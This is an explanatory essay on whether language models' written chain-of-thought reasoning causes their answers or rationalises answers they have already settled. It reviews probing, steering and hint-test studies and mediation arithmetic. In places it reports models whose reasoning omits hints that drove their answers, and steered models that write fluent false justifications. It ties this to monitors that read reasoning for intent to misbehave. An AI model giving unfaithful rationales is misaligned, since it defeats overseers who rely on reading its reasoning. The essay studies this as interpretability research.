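# Does written reasoning matter when a language model has already settled its answer?

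## The question and the three readings

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, often writes out its reasoning before it answers. When a user asks for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, the model may write that the Opera House is in Australia and that Australia's capital is Canberra, then answer "Canberra." Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT; a plainer name is written reasoning. At first, people got models to produce it by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. More recently, developers have built reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before every answer and are rewarded in training for correct answers.

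Researchers can sometimes predict a language model's answer from its internal numbers before it writes any reasoning, or long before it finishes. In those cases, the reasoning may look like a record of how the model reached its answer but be a justification that it makes up for an answer it already has. The text could also be a true but partial account of the model's internal computation. Or some of it could still help the model reach its answer.

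Which reading is right matters to people who rely on the written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) want developers to invest in automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) worry that a doctor or engineer will trust a persuasive rationale that omits what drove the answer.

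### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, it runs its whole input through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model then picks one, either the highest scorer or a random draw weighted by the scores. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, uses the example prompt "Every effort moves you". If the program picks a comma, the next forward pass receives the same four words plus the comma, and the pass after that receives one more token.

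When the model writes its final answer, its input contains the question and all the reasoning it has written since. Hugging Face's tutorial *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* explains that a mechanism called attention lets each pass look back over all of this input and weight some tokens more heavily than others. In the Opera House case, the pass that produces "Canberra" can draw on the word "Australia" in the reasoning. It can also draw on "Sydney Opera House" in the question without using the reasoning. The output looks the same either way, which is largely why it is hard to tell whether the reasoning mattered.

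A language model can use a result from its high layers in its low layers only by writing it down, because information inside the network moves only up through the layers and forward along the text. Once the result is a token in the input, the next pass can use every layer to compute the next step. This is why Korbak and colleagues describe written reasoning as working memory, and why they hold that any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the text at some point.

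### Reading and changing the activations

Activations are the internal numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and computes 2,560 numbers per token at each one, or about 87,000 per token in total. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays these out as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A cell in the grid can depend only on its own token and the tokens to its left, so researchers can test when the model reaches an answer. The activations at the question mark of the Opera House question cannot contain anything from the reasoning, because the model hasn't written any yet. If researchers can find "Canberra" there, the model reached it from the question alone. If "Canberra" appears only after the model has written "Australia", the model may have needed to write that step.

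The most common tool for finding a word among 87,000 numbers is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's answer from its activations alone. Researchers train it on activations from many questions, paired with the answers the model went on to give. They might train one on hundreds of yes-or-no questions about capital cities, then apply it to a new question at the last token before the reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues use a related tool called a lens, which ranks words by how strongly the activations in a cell favour them and needs no labelled answers. On the Opera House question, their lens ranks "Canberra" first in the upper layers at the question mark, before Gemma has written anything.

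But an answer that researchers can read from the model's activations may have no influence on what comes next. To find out whether it does, they have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

One way is steering. In the simplest version, researchers average the activations over cases where the model behaved one way, do the same for cases where it behaved the other way, and take the difference between the averages as a direction, *v*. Then, while the model runs, they add α*v* to the activations at some layer, where α sets the strength of the push. If the model is working from an internal "Australia", a push towards "New Zealand" should change the answer to Wellington.

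Activation patching is blunter. Researchers run the model on the same question about the Taj Mahal, copy the activations from some layer and token of that run, and paste them into the Opera House run. If the answer changes to New Delhi, the pasted activations carried the information the model was using. An example from Zahedi and colleagues shows why researchers do this. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, their lens could read "Texas" at two tokens. Swapping in another state nearly always changed the answer to that state's capital when done at one token, but rarely when done at the other.

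Forced answering needs no access to the model's activations. Researchers cut the reasoning off partway, say after "The Opera House is in Australia", and prompt the model to answer immediately. If the question is multiple-choice, they can also read the probability the model gives each option. By cutting at successive points, they can trace how the preferred answer changes as the reasoning gets longer.

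With these tools, we can call an answer settled when the model's internal state already favours it so strongly that it will normally be the final answer. A settled answer can be wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether the model will be correct from the question of when its own preference among the possible answers becomes stable. Only the second question concerns settling.

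### How the dispute arose

Written reasoning became popular around 2022 because it raised models' scores, especially in mathematics and logic. Readers soon also took it as an explanation of how models reached their answers, but two 2023 studies cast doubt on that. Turpin and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, slipped a bias into the prompt, for instance by always putting the right option in the same position. Models followed the pattern but didn't mention it in their explanations. This was an early example of what people now call a hint test. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or planted mistakes in it. Models often gave the same answer anyway, though how often varied widely by task.

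Lanham and colleagues studied faithfulness, which they define, following earlier work, as whether the stated reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Later disagreements arise partly because other authors define it differently. Barez and colleagues, whose position paper first appeared in 2025, require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, responded that hint tests fail to distinguish explanations that leave things out from those that mislead.

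The 2023 studies altered text and observed how models' answers changed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to study models' internal activity in earnest. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined whether step-by-step text is sometimes a plausible argument for a "foregone conclusion". One of its findings was that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme before it starts to write the line that ends in it. In later probing studies, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted models' answers from activations at the last token before the reasoning (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*), and Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did the same for a model's choice of whether to call an outside tool (*Therefore I am. I Think*). Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, worked with much larger models and could often read the answer to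 an easy question from the activations well before a reader of the text could have guessed it.

### Three readings of an early answer

The case for **post-hoc rationalisation** starts from Lanham and colleagues' point that reasoning can come before the answer on the page without causing it. Suppose that the activations already favour "Canberra" at the question mark, and that pushing them towards another answer changes what the model writes. Then the reasoning in between seems to play no part in choosing the answer. On this reading, the model writes it because training has made such explanations likely to follow such questions.

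There is even a reason training might push models this way. Cox and colleagues imagine a capable model answering a question so simple that one forward pass is enough, but with a mistake in its scratchpad. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore its scratchpad and be right. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though it does not follow from the model's reasoning. The most uncomfortable evidence for this reading comes from steering. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model into the opposite choice, it often went on to write a fluent case for the new one. If a model will argue for whichever answer it holds, a reader can learn from the argument which answer that was, but very little about where it came from.

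Someone who takes the text as a **compressed report** can accept that the model settled its answer early and still deny that the text is an invention. If the model's layers went through Australia to reach "Canberra" at the question mark, then the sentence "The Opera House is in Australia" is true of the computation, even though the model wrote it afterwards and would have answered "Canberra" without it. Zaman and Srivastava make the strongest argument for this reading. The computation in a transformer (the design that nearly all current language models share) is spread over many layers and positions at once, whereas text is one line of words, so any account in words must drop most of what happened. On this view, a missing factor, even an influential one, shows that the account is incomplete, but it takes further evidence to show that the account is unfaithful.

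This reading requires that what does appear in the text be true, but the text can be false. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked afterwards how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one. That seems more like a different method than a compression of the two paths. But the model gave this explanation on request, after answering, and what it writes beforehand may be more accurate.

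The Opera House question makes both of these readings look stronger than they are, because it takes only two lookups. A harder version would be to count the letters in the capital's name, multiply by the year the building opened, and add up the digits of the result. The product is 8 × 1973 = 15,784, and its digits add up to 25. A small model is unlikely to do all of this in one pass. It writes "15,784", and later passes read the number back and add its digits. Text like that is **load-bearing**, meaning that the answer depends on what it states. If the 15,784 were changed to 15,794, the model would probably answer 26.

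Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describe attention components that look back at the last written step to produce the next, so that the text serves as external memory. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted single steps in the reasoning of three models and found that the models followed the corrupted step more often on tasks that were harder for them. Because difficulty depends on the model, a small model could need a written step that a large model doesn't. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so, since a model may write out its steps from habit on a question it could have answered at once.

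Each extra token gives the model another forward pass, so writing might help even if the words meant nothing. Pan and colleagues cite work in which models solved complex tasks while producing rows of dots in place of reasoning, although Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from dots in the model they tested. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) sorts the field by whether the reasoning is attributed to the visible text, the hidden states, or the additional computation. Wang favours the hidden states as a default, with the text as only a "partial interface" to them, but accepts that the balance changes with the task.

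Different readings may be right in different cases. Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was readable early in the model's activations on questions that mostly call for recall, while on graduate-level science questions it tended to appear in the activations and the text at about the same time. The right reading can also change within a single response. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) and *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) both report a finding by Scalena and colleagues (2026) that the answer can stabilise at a fairly sharp point in a chain of reasoning, after which further steps have little effect on it. In the digit puzzle, the model might have "Canberra" before it writes a word, need the line with 15,784 on it to reach 25, and then spend another two paragraphs checking the sum without any effect on the answer.

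## What it would take for the text to be idle

Reasoning text is causally idle if the model would give the same answer with the same probability had it written something else or nothing at all. Settling on an answer early makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. A graph of the process with three points (the question, the text and the answer) helps show why.

One arrow runs directly from the question to the answer. A second route runs from the question to the text, then from the text to the answer. In the Opera House case, the model uses the direct route if it gets "Canberra" from the question alone, and the route through the text if it relies on having written "Australia". The text is idle only if there is no arrow from the text to the answer.

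A settled answer is evidence that the direct route exists, since a model that says "Canberra" when forced to answer at once can get there without writing anything. But when the model does write reasoning first, the final pass can still draw on that text. The early answer might reach the final pass only through the text. The internal "Canberra" would lead the model to write "the capital is Canberra", and the final pass would copy the word. A probe at the question mark would give the same reading whether the final pass used the direct route or copied from the text.

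Reasoning can't affect an answer written before it, because a language model cannot look ahead. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a paper on models that choose actions from images, compares a model that reasons and then decides with one that decides and then explains. Any mistake in the first model's reasoning can affect its decision, but researchers have to test whether it does.

We can also put the condition in terms of probability. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) splits the chance of a given text and answer into two factors, which (leaving out the instructions in the prompt) are

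P(text, answer | question) = P(text | question) × P(answer | question, text)

The text is strictly idle if the last factor is the same whatever the text is. Very little reasoning could pass that test, since a page that repeated the wrong answer in every line would probably change the last factor slightly in most models. So a claim that the text is idle has to specify which changes it covers, such as deleting the text, planting one mistake in it, or replacing it with an argument for a different answer.

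### Looking for the arrows

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tried to find out which arrows are present in practice. They tested four models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on six arithmetic and logic tasks, for 24 pairs of model and task. To test the arrow from the text, they kept the instructions constant and replaced the model's reasoning with either a correct worked solution, where the dataset had one, or a version corrupted with random digits or negated statements. To test the direct arrow, they kept the reasoning constant and either reworded the instructions or added a line suggesting a wrong answer. They counted an arrow as present if accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount.

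GPT-3.5 behaved differently on two kinds of arithmetic. On grade-school word problems it got 74% right with its own reasoning, 100% with the correct solution pasted in and 2% with the corrupted one, while changes to the instructions made almost no difference. This is a causal chain, in which the instructions affect the answer only through the text. On sums of six- and nine-digit numbers it got 78% right with its own reasoning, 77% with the correct working and 76% with the corrupted working, but a wrong suggestion in the instructions cut accuracy to 23% with the reasoning unchanged. Bao and colleagues call this a common cause, meaning that the instructions influence the text and the answer separately. Consistent with this, when GPT-3.5 made a mistake in its written addition, it still gave the right sum more than 60% of the time.

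Across the 24 pairs they found four causal chains, five common causes, ten cases with all the arrows present, and five cases they call isolation, where neither the instructions nor the text moved the answer. The label "isolation" is a little misleading because their "instructions" are the task description, the examples and the wording, while the question itself stays the same. In an isolated pair, the model may be going directly from question to answer. Together with the five common causes, that would make ten of the 24 pairs in which the text had no detectable effect on the answer.

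"No detectable effect" is a weaker claim than "idle". Bao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers go from right to wrong with how many go from wrong to right. If a change to the text spoils forty correct answers and repairs forty wrong ones, the test detects no effect, and it doesn't count switches from one wrong answer to another. They regard every pair as some mixture of reasoning and explaining, since even the statistically insignificant effects were rarely zero.

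### Dividing an effect between the routes

If both arrows are usually there, it is more useful to know how strong each one is. The standard way to measure this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). His running example is a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's direct effect is the effect of giving patients the drug while keeping their aspirin at whatever they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving them the aspirin they would have taken with it.

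Let Y(*t*, *m*) be the outcome with treatment *t* (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and aspirin intake *m*. Let M₀ be a patient's aspirin intake without the drug, and M₁ with it. E is the average over patients.

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀)]

For a language model, a hint in the prompt corresponds to the drug, the written reasoning to the aspirin, and the probability of the hinted answer to recovery. Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects this way in real models and often found that neither was zero. The table below uses invented numbers for a multiple-choice question where the hint is that a professor thinks the answer is C. Each cell gives the probability that the model answers C.

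| | Reasoning written for the plain question | Reasoning written for the hinted question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Hinted question | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The direct effect, from changing only the question, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The indirect effect, from changing only the text, is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.55, which is 0.05 less than the total effect.

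The arithmetic is correct. The hint adds 0.20 when the model reads its original reasoning, but 0.25 (from 0.45 to 0.70) when it reads the reasoning that the hint produced, so its effect is slightly larger alongside text that already leans towards C. The extra 0.05 comes from combining the hint with the reasoning it produced, and assigning it to either route would be arbitrary. Epidemiologists call it the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out the formula, which here gives 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.05. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that researchers often treat it as a nuisance when it can be informative.

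The direct and indirect effects add up to the total if the indirect effect is measured with the treatment switched on, as in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Here that means keeping the hint in the prompt and changing only the text, which gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. Pearl (2014) describes the difference between the two indirect effects in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*. The 0.40 is the part of the hint's effect *owed to* the text, which would disappear if the text couldn't respond to the hint. The 0.35 is the part *explained by* the text, which the text would produce even without the hint in the prompt. From the same four numbers, one person could report that 58% of the hint's effect goes through the reasoning, and another could report 67%.

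The gap can be much bigger than this. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the patient recovers when given the drug.

These quantities are very hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a language model, researchers can run the same question as often as they like and paste in whatever reasoning they choose, so they can fill in all four cells. They need to average over several texts, since the model may write something different each time.

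The "direct" effect bypasses the words of the reasoning, but not necessarily the computation the model does while processing them. When researchers put the hint in the prompt and paste in the old text, the model recomputes its activations at every token of that text, and the hint can influence them. Some of the 0.20 could come from this computation, much as a row of dots might give the model room to compute. A large direct effect therefore shows that the answer can change without the words changing, but not that the model would have reached the same answer with no text there at all.

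### One question, three verdicts

How researchers change the reasoning matters as much as which formula they use. Suppose a model answers B to some question 80% of the time without reasoning and 95% of the time with its own reasoning, but only 30% of the time when researchers replace that reasoning with an argument for A.

When the reasoning is deleted, B is still the model's most likely answer, which suggests that the text is idle. B's probability does fall by 15 percentage points, which may seem modest, but the share of other answers rises from 5% to 20%. Replacing the reasoning with the argument for A lowers B's probability by 65 points, which suggests that the model depends heavily on what it reads.

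All three tests measure something real. Deleting the text shows whether the model needs it to arrive at B. The change in probability shows how much this particular text contributed. Substitution shows whether text *could* overrule the answer the model already favours, but it gives little evidence about what the model's own reasoning did on this occasion. The text in this example is not idle under the definition used here, which covers the answer's probability as well as the answer, but it is not the source of B either, since the model would usually have said B anyway.

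Cox and colleagues found this in real models. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer more than half the time on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though reasoning helped accuracy least on that task. They take the ellipsis result as the direct evidence that the answer came first, and treat whether text can later override it as a separate question. That seems right to me about where the answer came from, but it means that their models settled on an answer early and the text could still change it.

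### When either route is enough

Deleting the text as a test has a deeper problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. If a picture hangs from two nails, each strong enough to hold it, the picture stays up when either one is removed. Someone who tests the nails one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the picture falls when both are removed.

On an easy question, a language model's internal answer and its written answer can each be enough to produce the final answer. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.96 when it has both, 0.95 when researchers remove either one, and 0.10 when they remove both. Anyone who called the text idle because deleting it alone lowers the probability by only 0.01 would have to call the internal answer idle for the same reason.

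Starting with neither route and adding one gives the opposite impression. The internal answer alone adds 0.85, and so does the text alone, but the two together add only 0.86. In Pearl's terms, nearly the whole effect is "explained by" the text, because the text alone can produce it, but almost none is "owed to" the text, because the internal answer can produce it without the text. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) interprets a high indirect effect as a sign that a model relies more on its reasoning steps than on the problem itself. The Canberra example is a reason for caution about that interpretation, because its indirect effect is as high as it could reasonably be and its direct effect is just as high.

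*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar process inside the network, called self-repair, in which other components make up for part of the loss when one is removed. The effect of deleting a component, or a paragraph, can therefore be smaller than its contribution before the deletion. Testing both routes separately and together addresses this problem, and requires more runs but no new technique.

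When the written reasoning and the model's internal route would each be enough to produce the answer, the text is more or less idle for predicting that answer, because the model would have said "Canberra" without it. The text still matters for understanding the model, because it would have led the model to the answer if the internal route had failed, and the model might need it on a slightly harder question.

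### What text can do for an answer the model already favours

So far the text has only been a second way of reaching the same answer. It can also do at least four things that the early answer does not.

The simplest effect the text could have is to raise the model's confidence in answer B, for example from 80% to 95%. If the program running the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the model will answer B about 15 more times in every 100 runs.

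Text can also act as a veto, stopping a model from giving the answer it was leaning towards. A model may lean towards calling 91 a prime number, write down that 7 × 13 = 91, and then answer that it isn't prime. This effect is hard to study because the check matters even when it leaves the answer unchanged. If the number is prime, deleting the check changes nothing, and averaged over many easy questions its effect will look tiny. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' study of tool calls, the probe's reading before the reasoning agreed with its reading at the end more than 80% of the time. Some of the remaining cases, where the reading changed, could be vetoes.

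A third job is to carry out the decision. An early answer may be only a leaning, which becomes final because the model writes sentences that agree with it and then reads them in later passes. Esakkiraja and colleagues found a hint of this. On one benchmark, their strongest push towards calling a tool changed the decision of a small model, Qwen3-4B, 62% of the time when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. It's not obvious why reasoning would make the model easier to push if the text had no effect on the answer. But the researchers pushed at every token, so the model was pushed for longer when it wrote more, which may explain some of the difference.

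Finally, text can supply details that the answer needs. In another of their examples, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Before any reasoning, the probe gives a probability above 99.9% that the model will call a tool. The model then works out in writing that the right tool is the one that searches for hair stylists by city, that the city is Pleasanton, and that it should set the "unisex" option to true. The decision to call a tool was settled before the first word, but the probe could not show whether the choice of tool and settings was too, because the researchers trained it only to tell calling from not calling. Many early-answer results concern a choice between two options, which may leave nothing for the text to supply, but most of what people ask language models for takes more than a choice between two options.

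### The experiment that would separate the routes

The ideal experiment for finding out whether an early answer acts through the text or independently of it would change the model's state just before the reasoning starts and leave everything else alone. An experimenter could run the model normally and save its reasoning, then run it again, steering or patching the activations towards a different answer at the last token before the reasoning and not interfering after that. In one version of the second run, they would paste the saved reasoning back in and let the model answer. In the other, they would let the model write new reasoning and then answer.

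If the answer flips equally often in both versions, the early state doesn't need the text to reach the answer. If it flips only when the model writes new reasoning, the early state affects the answer through the text, even if a probe could clearly read the answer beforehand. A flip rate of, for example, 30% with the old text and 80% with new text would mean that the early state affects the answer both directly and through the text. To measure the indirect effect alone, researchers would also need to paste the new reasoning into a run whose early state they hadn't changed. That would complete the same four cells as in the hint example.

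The saved reasoning often ends by stating the answer, which the model could copy, so the researchers should cut that line in every version. They would need to record probabilities as well as answers. They would also need a control, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, because a hard enough push in any direction can make a model answer badly.

Robins (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, splits a treatment into components that each act along a single route, so that a future randomised trial could test mediation. Researchers could do this almost literally with a language model by changing its state only while it writes its reasoning, or only when it answers.

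No full run of this experiment has turned up. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, so they may partly have been pushing on the answer directly. The steered model sometimes wrote mostly correct reasoning and then gave an answer that didn't follow from it, which suggests that steering can change the answer without going through the text. But they point out that a push on the answer tokens would produce the same result, and they leave separating the two to future work. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their steering direction from the model's state before the reasoning but also applied it throughout. The closest study is *Beyond a Single Direction* by Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), on when a model declines a request. Their steering changed the outcome in 39% of cases when the original reasoning was kept in place and in 94% when the model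 rewrote it. They also steered at every token, though, and tested only one model.

Until someone runs it, the case for each reading rests on several weaker tests taken together. The table below gives the result we should expect from each test if one reading fully explained the model's behavior on a given question. Early stopping and editing can't distinguish a made-up justification from a true but partial report, because the answer doesn't depend on the text in either case. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the steps in the text match steps in the activations.

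| Test | Post-hoc rationalisation | Compressed report | Load-bearing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing before the reasoning | The final answer is readable; the steps the text will give need not be | The final answer is readable, and so are the main steps that the text will give | At most a weak leaning is readable until the model writes the step it needs |
| Steering the state before the reasoning | The answer flips even with the old text pasted in; new text argues for the new answer whether or not its claims are true | The answer flips even with the old text pasted in; new text gives the steps that the model now computes | The answer flips only if the model writes new text; pasting in the old text brings the old answer back |
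| Early stopping | Same answer, with about the same probability, wherever the cut falls | Same answer, with about the same probability, wherever the cut falls | A cut before the needed step gives a different answer or a guess |
| Editing steps | The answer ignores the edit | The answer ignores the edit | The answer follows the edit |
| Hint tests | The hint changes the answer directly, and the text gives other reasons that played no part | The hint changes the answer directly; the text may leave it out, but the reasons it does give played a part | The hint changes the answer mostly by changing the text, whether or not the text mentions it |

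## Finding and changing an answer before the reasoning starts

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing an answer that exists before the written reasoning. In both, researchers looked for the answer in the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, then steered the model towards the opposite answer and read what it wrote. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied yes-or-no questions in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a revised version of their *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the choice of whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather lookup.

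### Reading the answer at the last colon

Cox and colleagues used five small models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. In four separate tasks, each model judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from a few premises about the order of some objects, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable. Every prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon is the last token before the model starts writing.

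The probe is about as simple as a probe can be. The researchers let the model reason its way through 500 training questions, split the questions by its final answer, and averaged the activations at the colon within each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages, which they computed separately at each layer:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question with activations *x* at the colon, the score is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*:

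score = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

A high score means the activations resemble those from questions the model went on to answer "yes". Because the researchers fitted only two averages, the probe has little capacity to solve a question by itself. They also shuffled whether option A or B meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the AUC on 500 new questions per task. It also shows how much accuracy the models gained by reasoning, and how often their answers changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a misleading argument.

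| Task | Probe AUC, range over the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

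On the anachronism and social tasks, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, and reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the probe did much worse. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out answers to deduction questions while they write, which fits what Boppana and colleagues saw in larger models on recall questions and harder questions.

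Some results don't fit this explanation. On the sports task, the probe's average AUC was 0.91, yet reasoning helped nearly as much as it did on deduction, and every model gained at least seven points. On deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, far more than any other model, even though the probe predicted its answers best. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. A low AUC may mean that a model needs its written reasoning, but it may also mean that the model's answers are close to guesses, which no probe could predict. Gemma 2 2B got 62% of the yes-or-no deduction questions right whether it reasoned or not.

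Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms rose from 75% to 87% with reasoning, although the probe had already separated its eventual answers perfectly at the colon. The model's own reasoning may have added nothing. In the no-reasoning condition, the researchers also removed the reasoning from the four worked examples, so the gain may have come from those examples instead. The ellipsis test keeps the reasoning in the examples, and it changed only 6% of this model's answers.

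To interpret the direction *w*, Cox and colleagues found the vocabulary tokens it promotes most. Much of the output was gibberish, but "impossible" came up repeatedly on the "yes" side of the anachronism probes, and "inappropriate", "prohibited" and "unacceptable" on the "no" side of the social ones. They infer that the probe picks up a general concept, such as implausibility, that indicates the answer when it is active for a particular question. It remains unclear whether such a concept amounts to a settled answer.

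### The same reading for tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, whose written reasoning should be more likely to matter. Their main benchmark, When2Call, gives the model a request and a list of tools. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or state that none of the tools is suitable. The researchers reduced this to a choice between calling a tool and not calling one, and did the same with a second benchmark, BFCL. They then trained a separate probe for each of nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends.

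Before the model had written anything, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC then fell sharply to a low about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to the uncertainty that thinking introduces, but it could instead come from which token is probed. The token just before the reasoning is a fixed part of the prompt's format, so its activations differ between questions mostly in what the model has gathered from the prompt. A token 5% of the way in could be any word, and its activations must also help predict the next word. Later passes can still attend to the earlier token, so the model's leaning could survive even while a probe on the current token detects it less well.

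The early and late probe readings differed on up to one question in five. Some of these differences will be errors by the early probe and others will be changes in the model's answer, but the probe scores alone can't show which are which.

### Taking the text away, or turning it round

Cox and colleagues ran the ellipsis test on 50 questions per task that each model had answered correctly. On yes-or-no questions, the low flip rates understate how much the written reasoning mattered, because a model that lost its answer along with the text and had to guess would still give its original answer half the time. Gemma 2 9B's 20% flip rate on deduction could therefore mean that the text decided the answer on as many as 40% of the questions. That would fit the large accuracy gain this model got from reasoning on that task.

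The flip rate exceeded 20% only on the sports task, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (32%) and Gemma 2 9B (52%). Gemma's rate is about what guessing would produce, yet the probe had an AUC of 0.96 for that model and task. Perhaps the probe could read the early answer but the model couldn't use it without the text. More likely the prompt confused the model, since a bare ellipsis is odd after four worked examples with full reasoning, and the model got 78% right when asked for just an answer.

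On deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer on all 50 questions when the ellipsis replaced its reasoning, although the probe could barely predict that answer at the colon (AUC 0.69). The model may not have reached an answer by the colon, but could still work out the answer directly from the question in the pass that had to produce it. If so, it didn't need the written reasoning for those answers, even though it hadn't settled on them early. Alternatively, the model may lean towards one answer on deduction questions regardless of their content.

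Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 create the misleading version by making small edits to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Models followed the edited text most often on anachronisms, even though reasoning had added little to their accuracy there. This may be because the argument is so short that changing one word almost gives away the answer.

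### Pushing the answer the other way

To check whether the direction *w* has any influence on the answer, Cox and colleagues steered with it. At the layer where the probe had worked best, they added it to the activations of every token *t* after the prompt:

x̃(t) = x(t) + αw

They used only questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. They raised α in steps until it reached 20 or they could no longer make out an answer in the model's output.

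Steering along *w* flipped the answer in more than half of cases. But a push strong enough to disrupt a model would also flip about half its answers to yes-or-no questions, because the model would be guessing. The researchers therefore also pushed in random directions, at right angles to *w* and with the same length. The share of answers these pushes flipped levelled off at about 50%, as expected from guessing. Pushing along *w* flipped more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task. The gap was widest for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because the random pushes flipped fewer answers in these larger models. The evidence that *w* encodes the answer is therefore good for those two models and weaker for the smallest ones, where random pushes flipped nearly as many answers as pushes along *w*.

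As a cleaner control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size. This flipped none of the tool decisions.

### Messi at the free-throw line

The reasoning a steered model writes is more informative than how often its answer flips. One example from Cox and colleagues is the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw." Without steering, a model might write that Messi is a soccer player and that free throws belong to basketball, and conclude that the sentence is implausible. If steering pushes the model towards "plausible", it can reach that answer in two ways. It can write that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this **confabulation**, where at least one premise is false but the conclusion follows from the premises. Or it can write the true facts about Messi and free throws and answer "plausible"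 anyway. This is **non-entailment**, where the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

The steered Qwen 2.5 1.5B was told that a golfer called Mel finished above another called Ada, and was asked whether Ada could have come first. It copied out the premise, wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada finished first. On another question, the steered Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand and then called that statement implausible.

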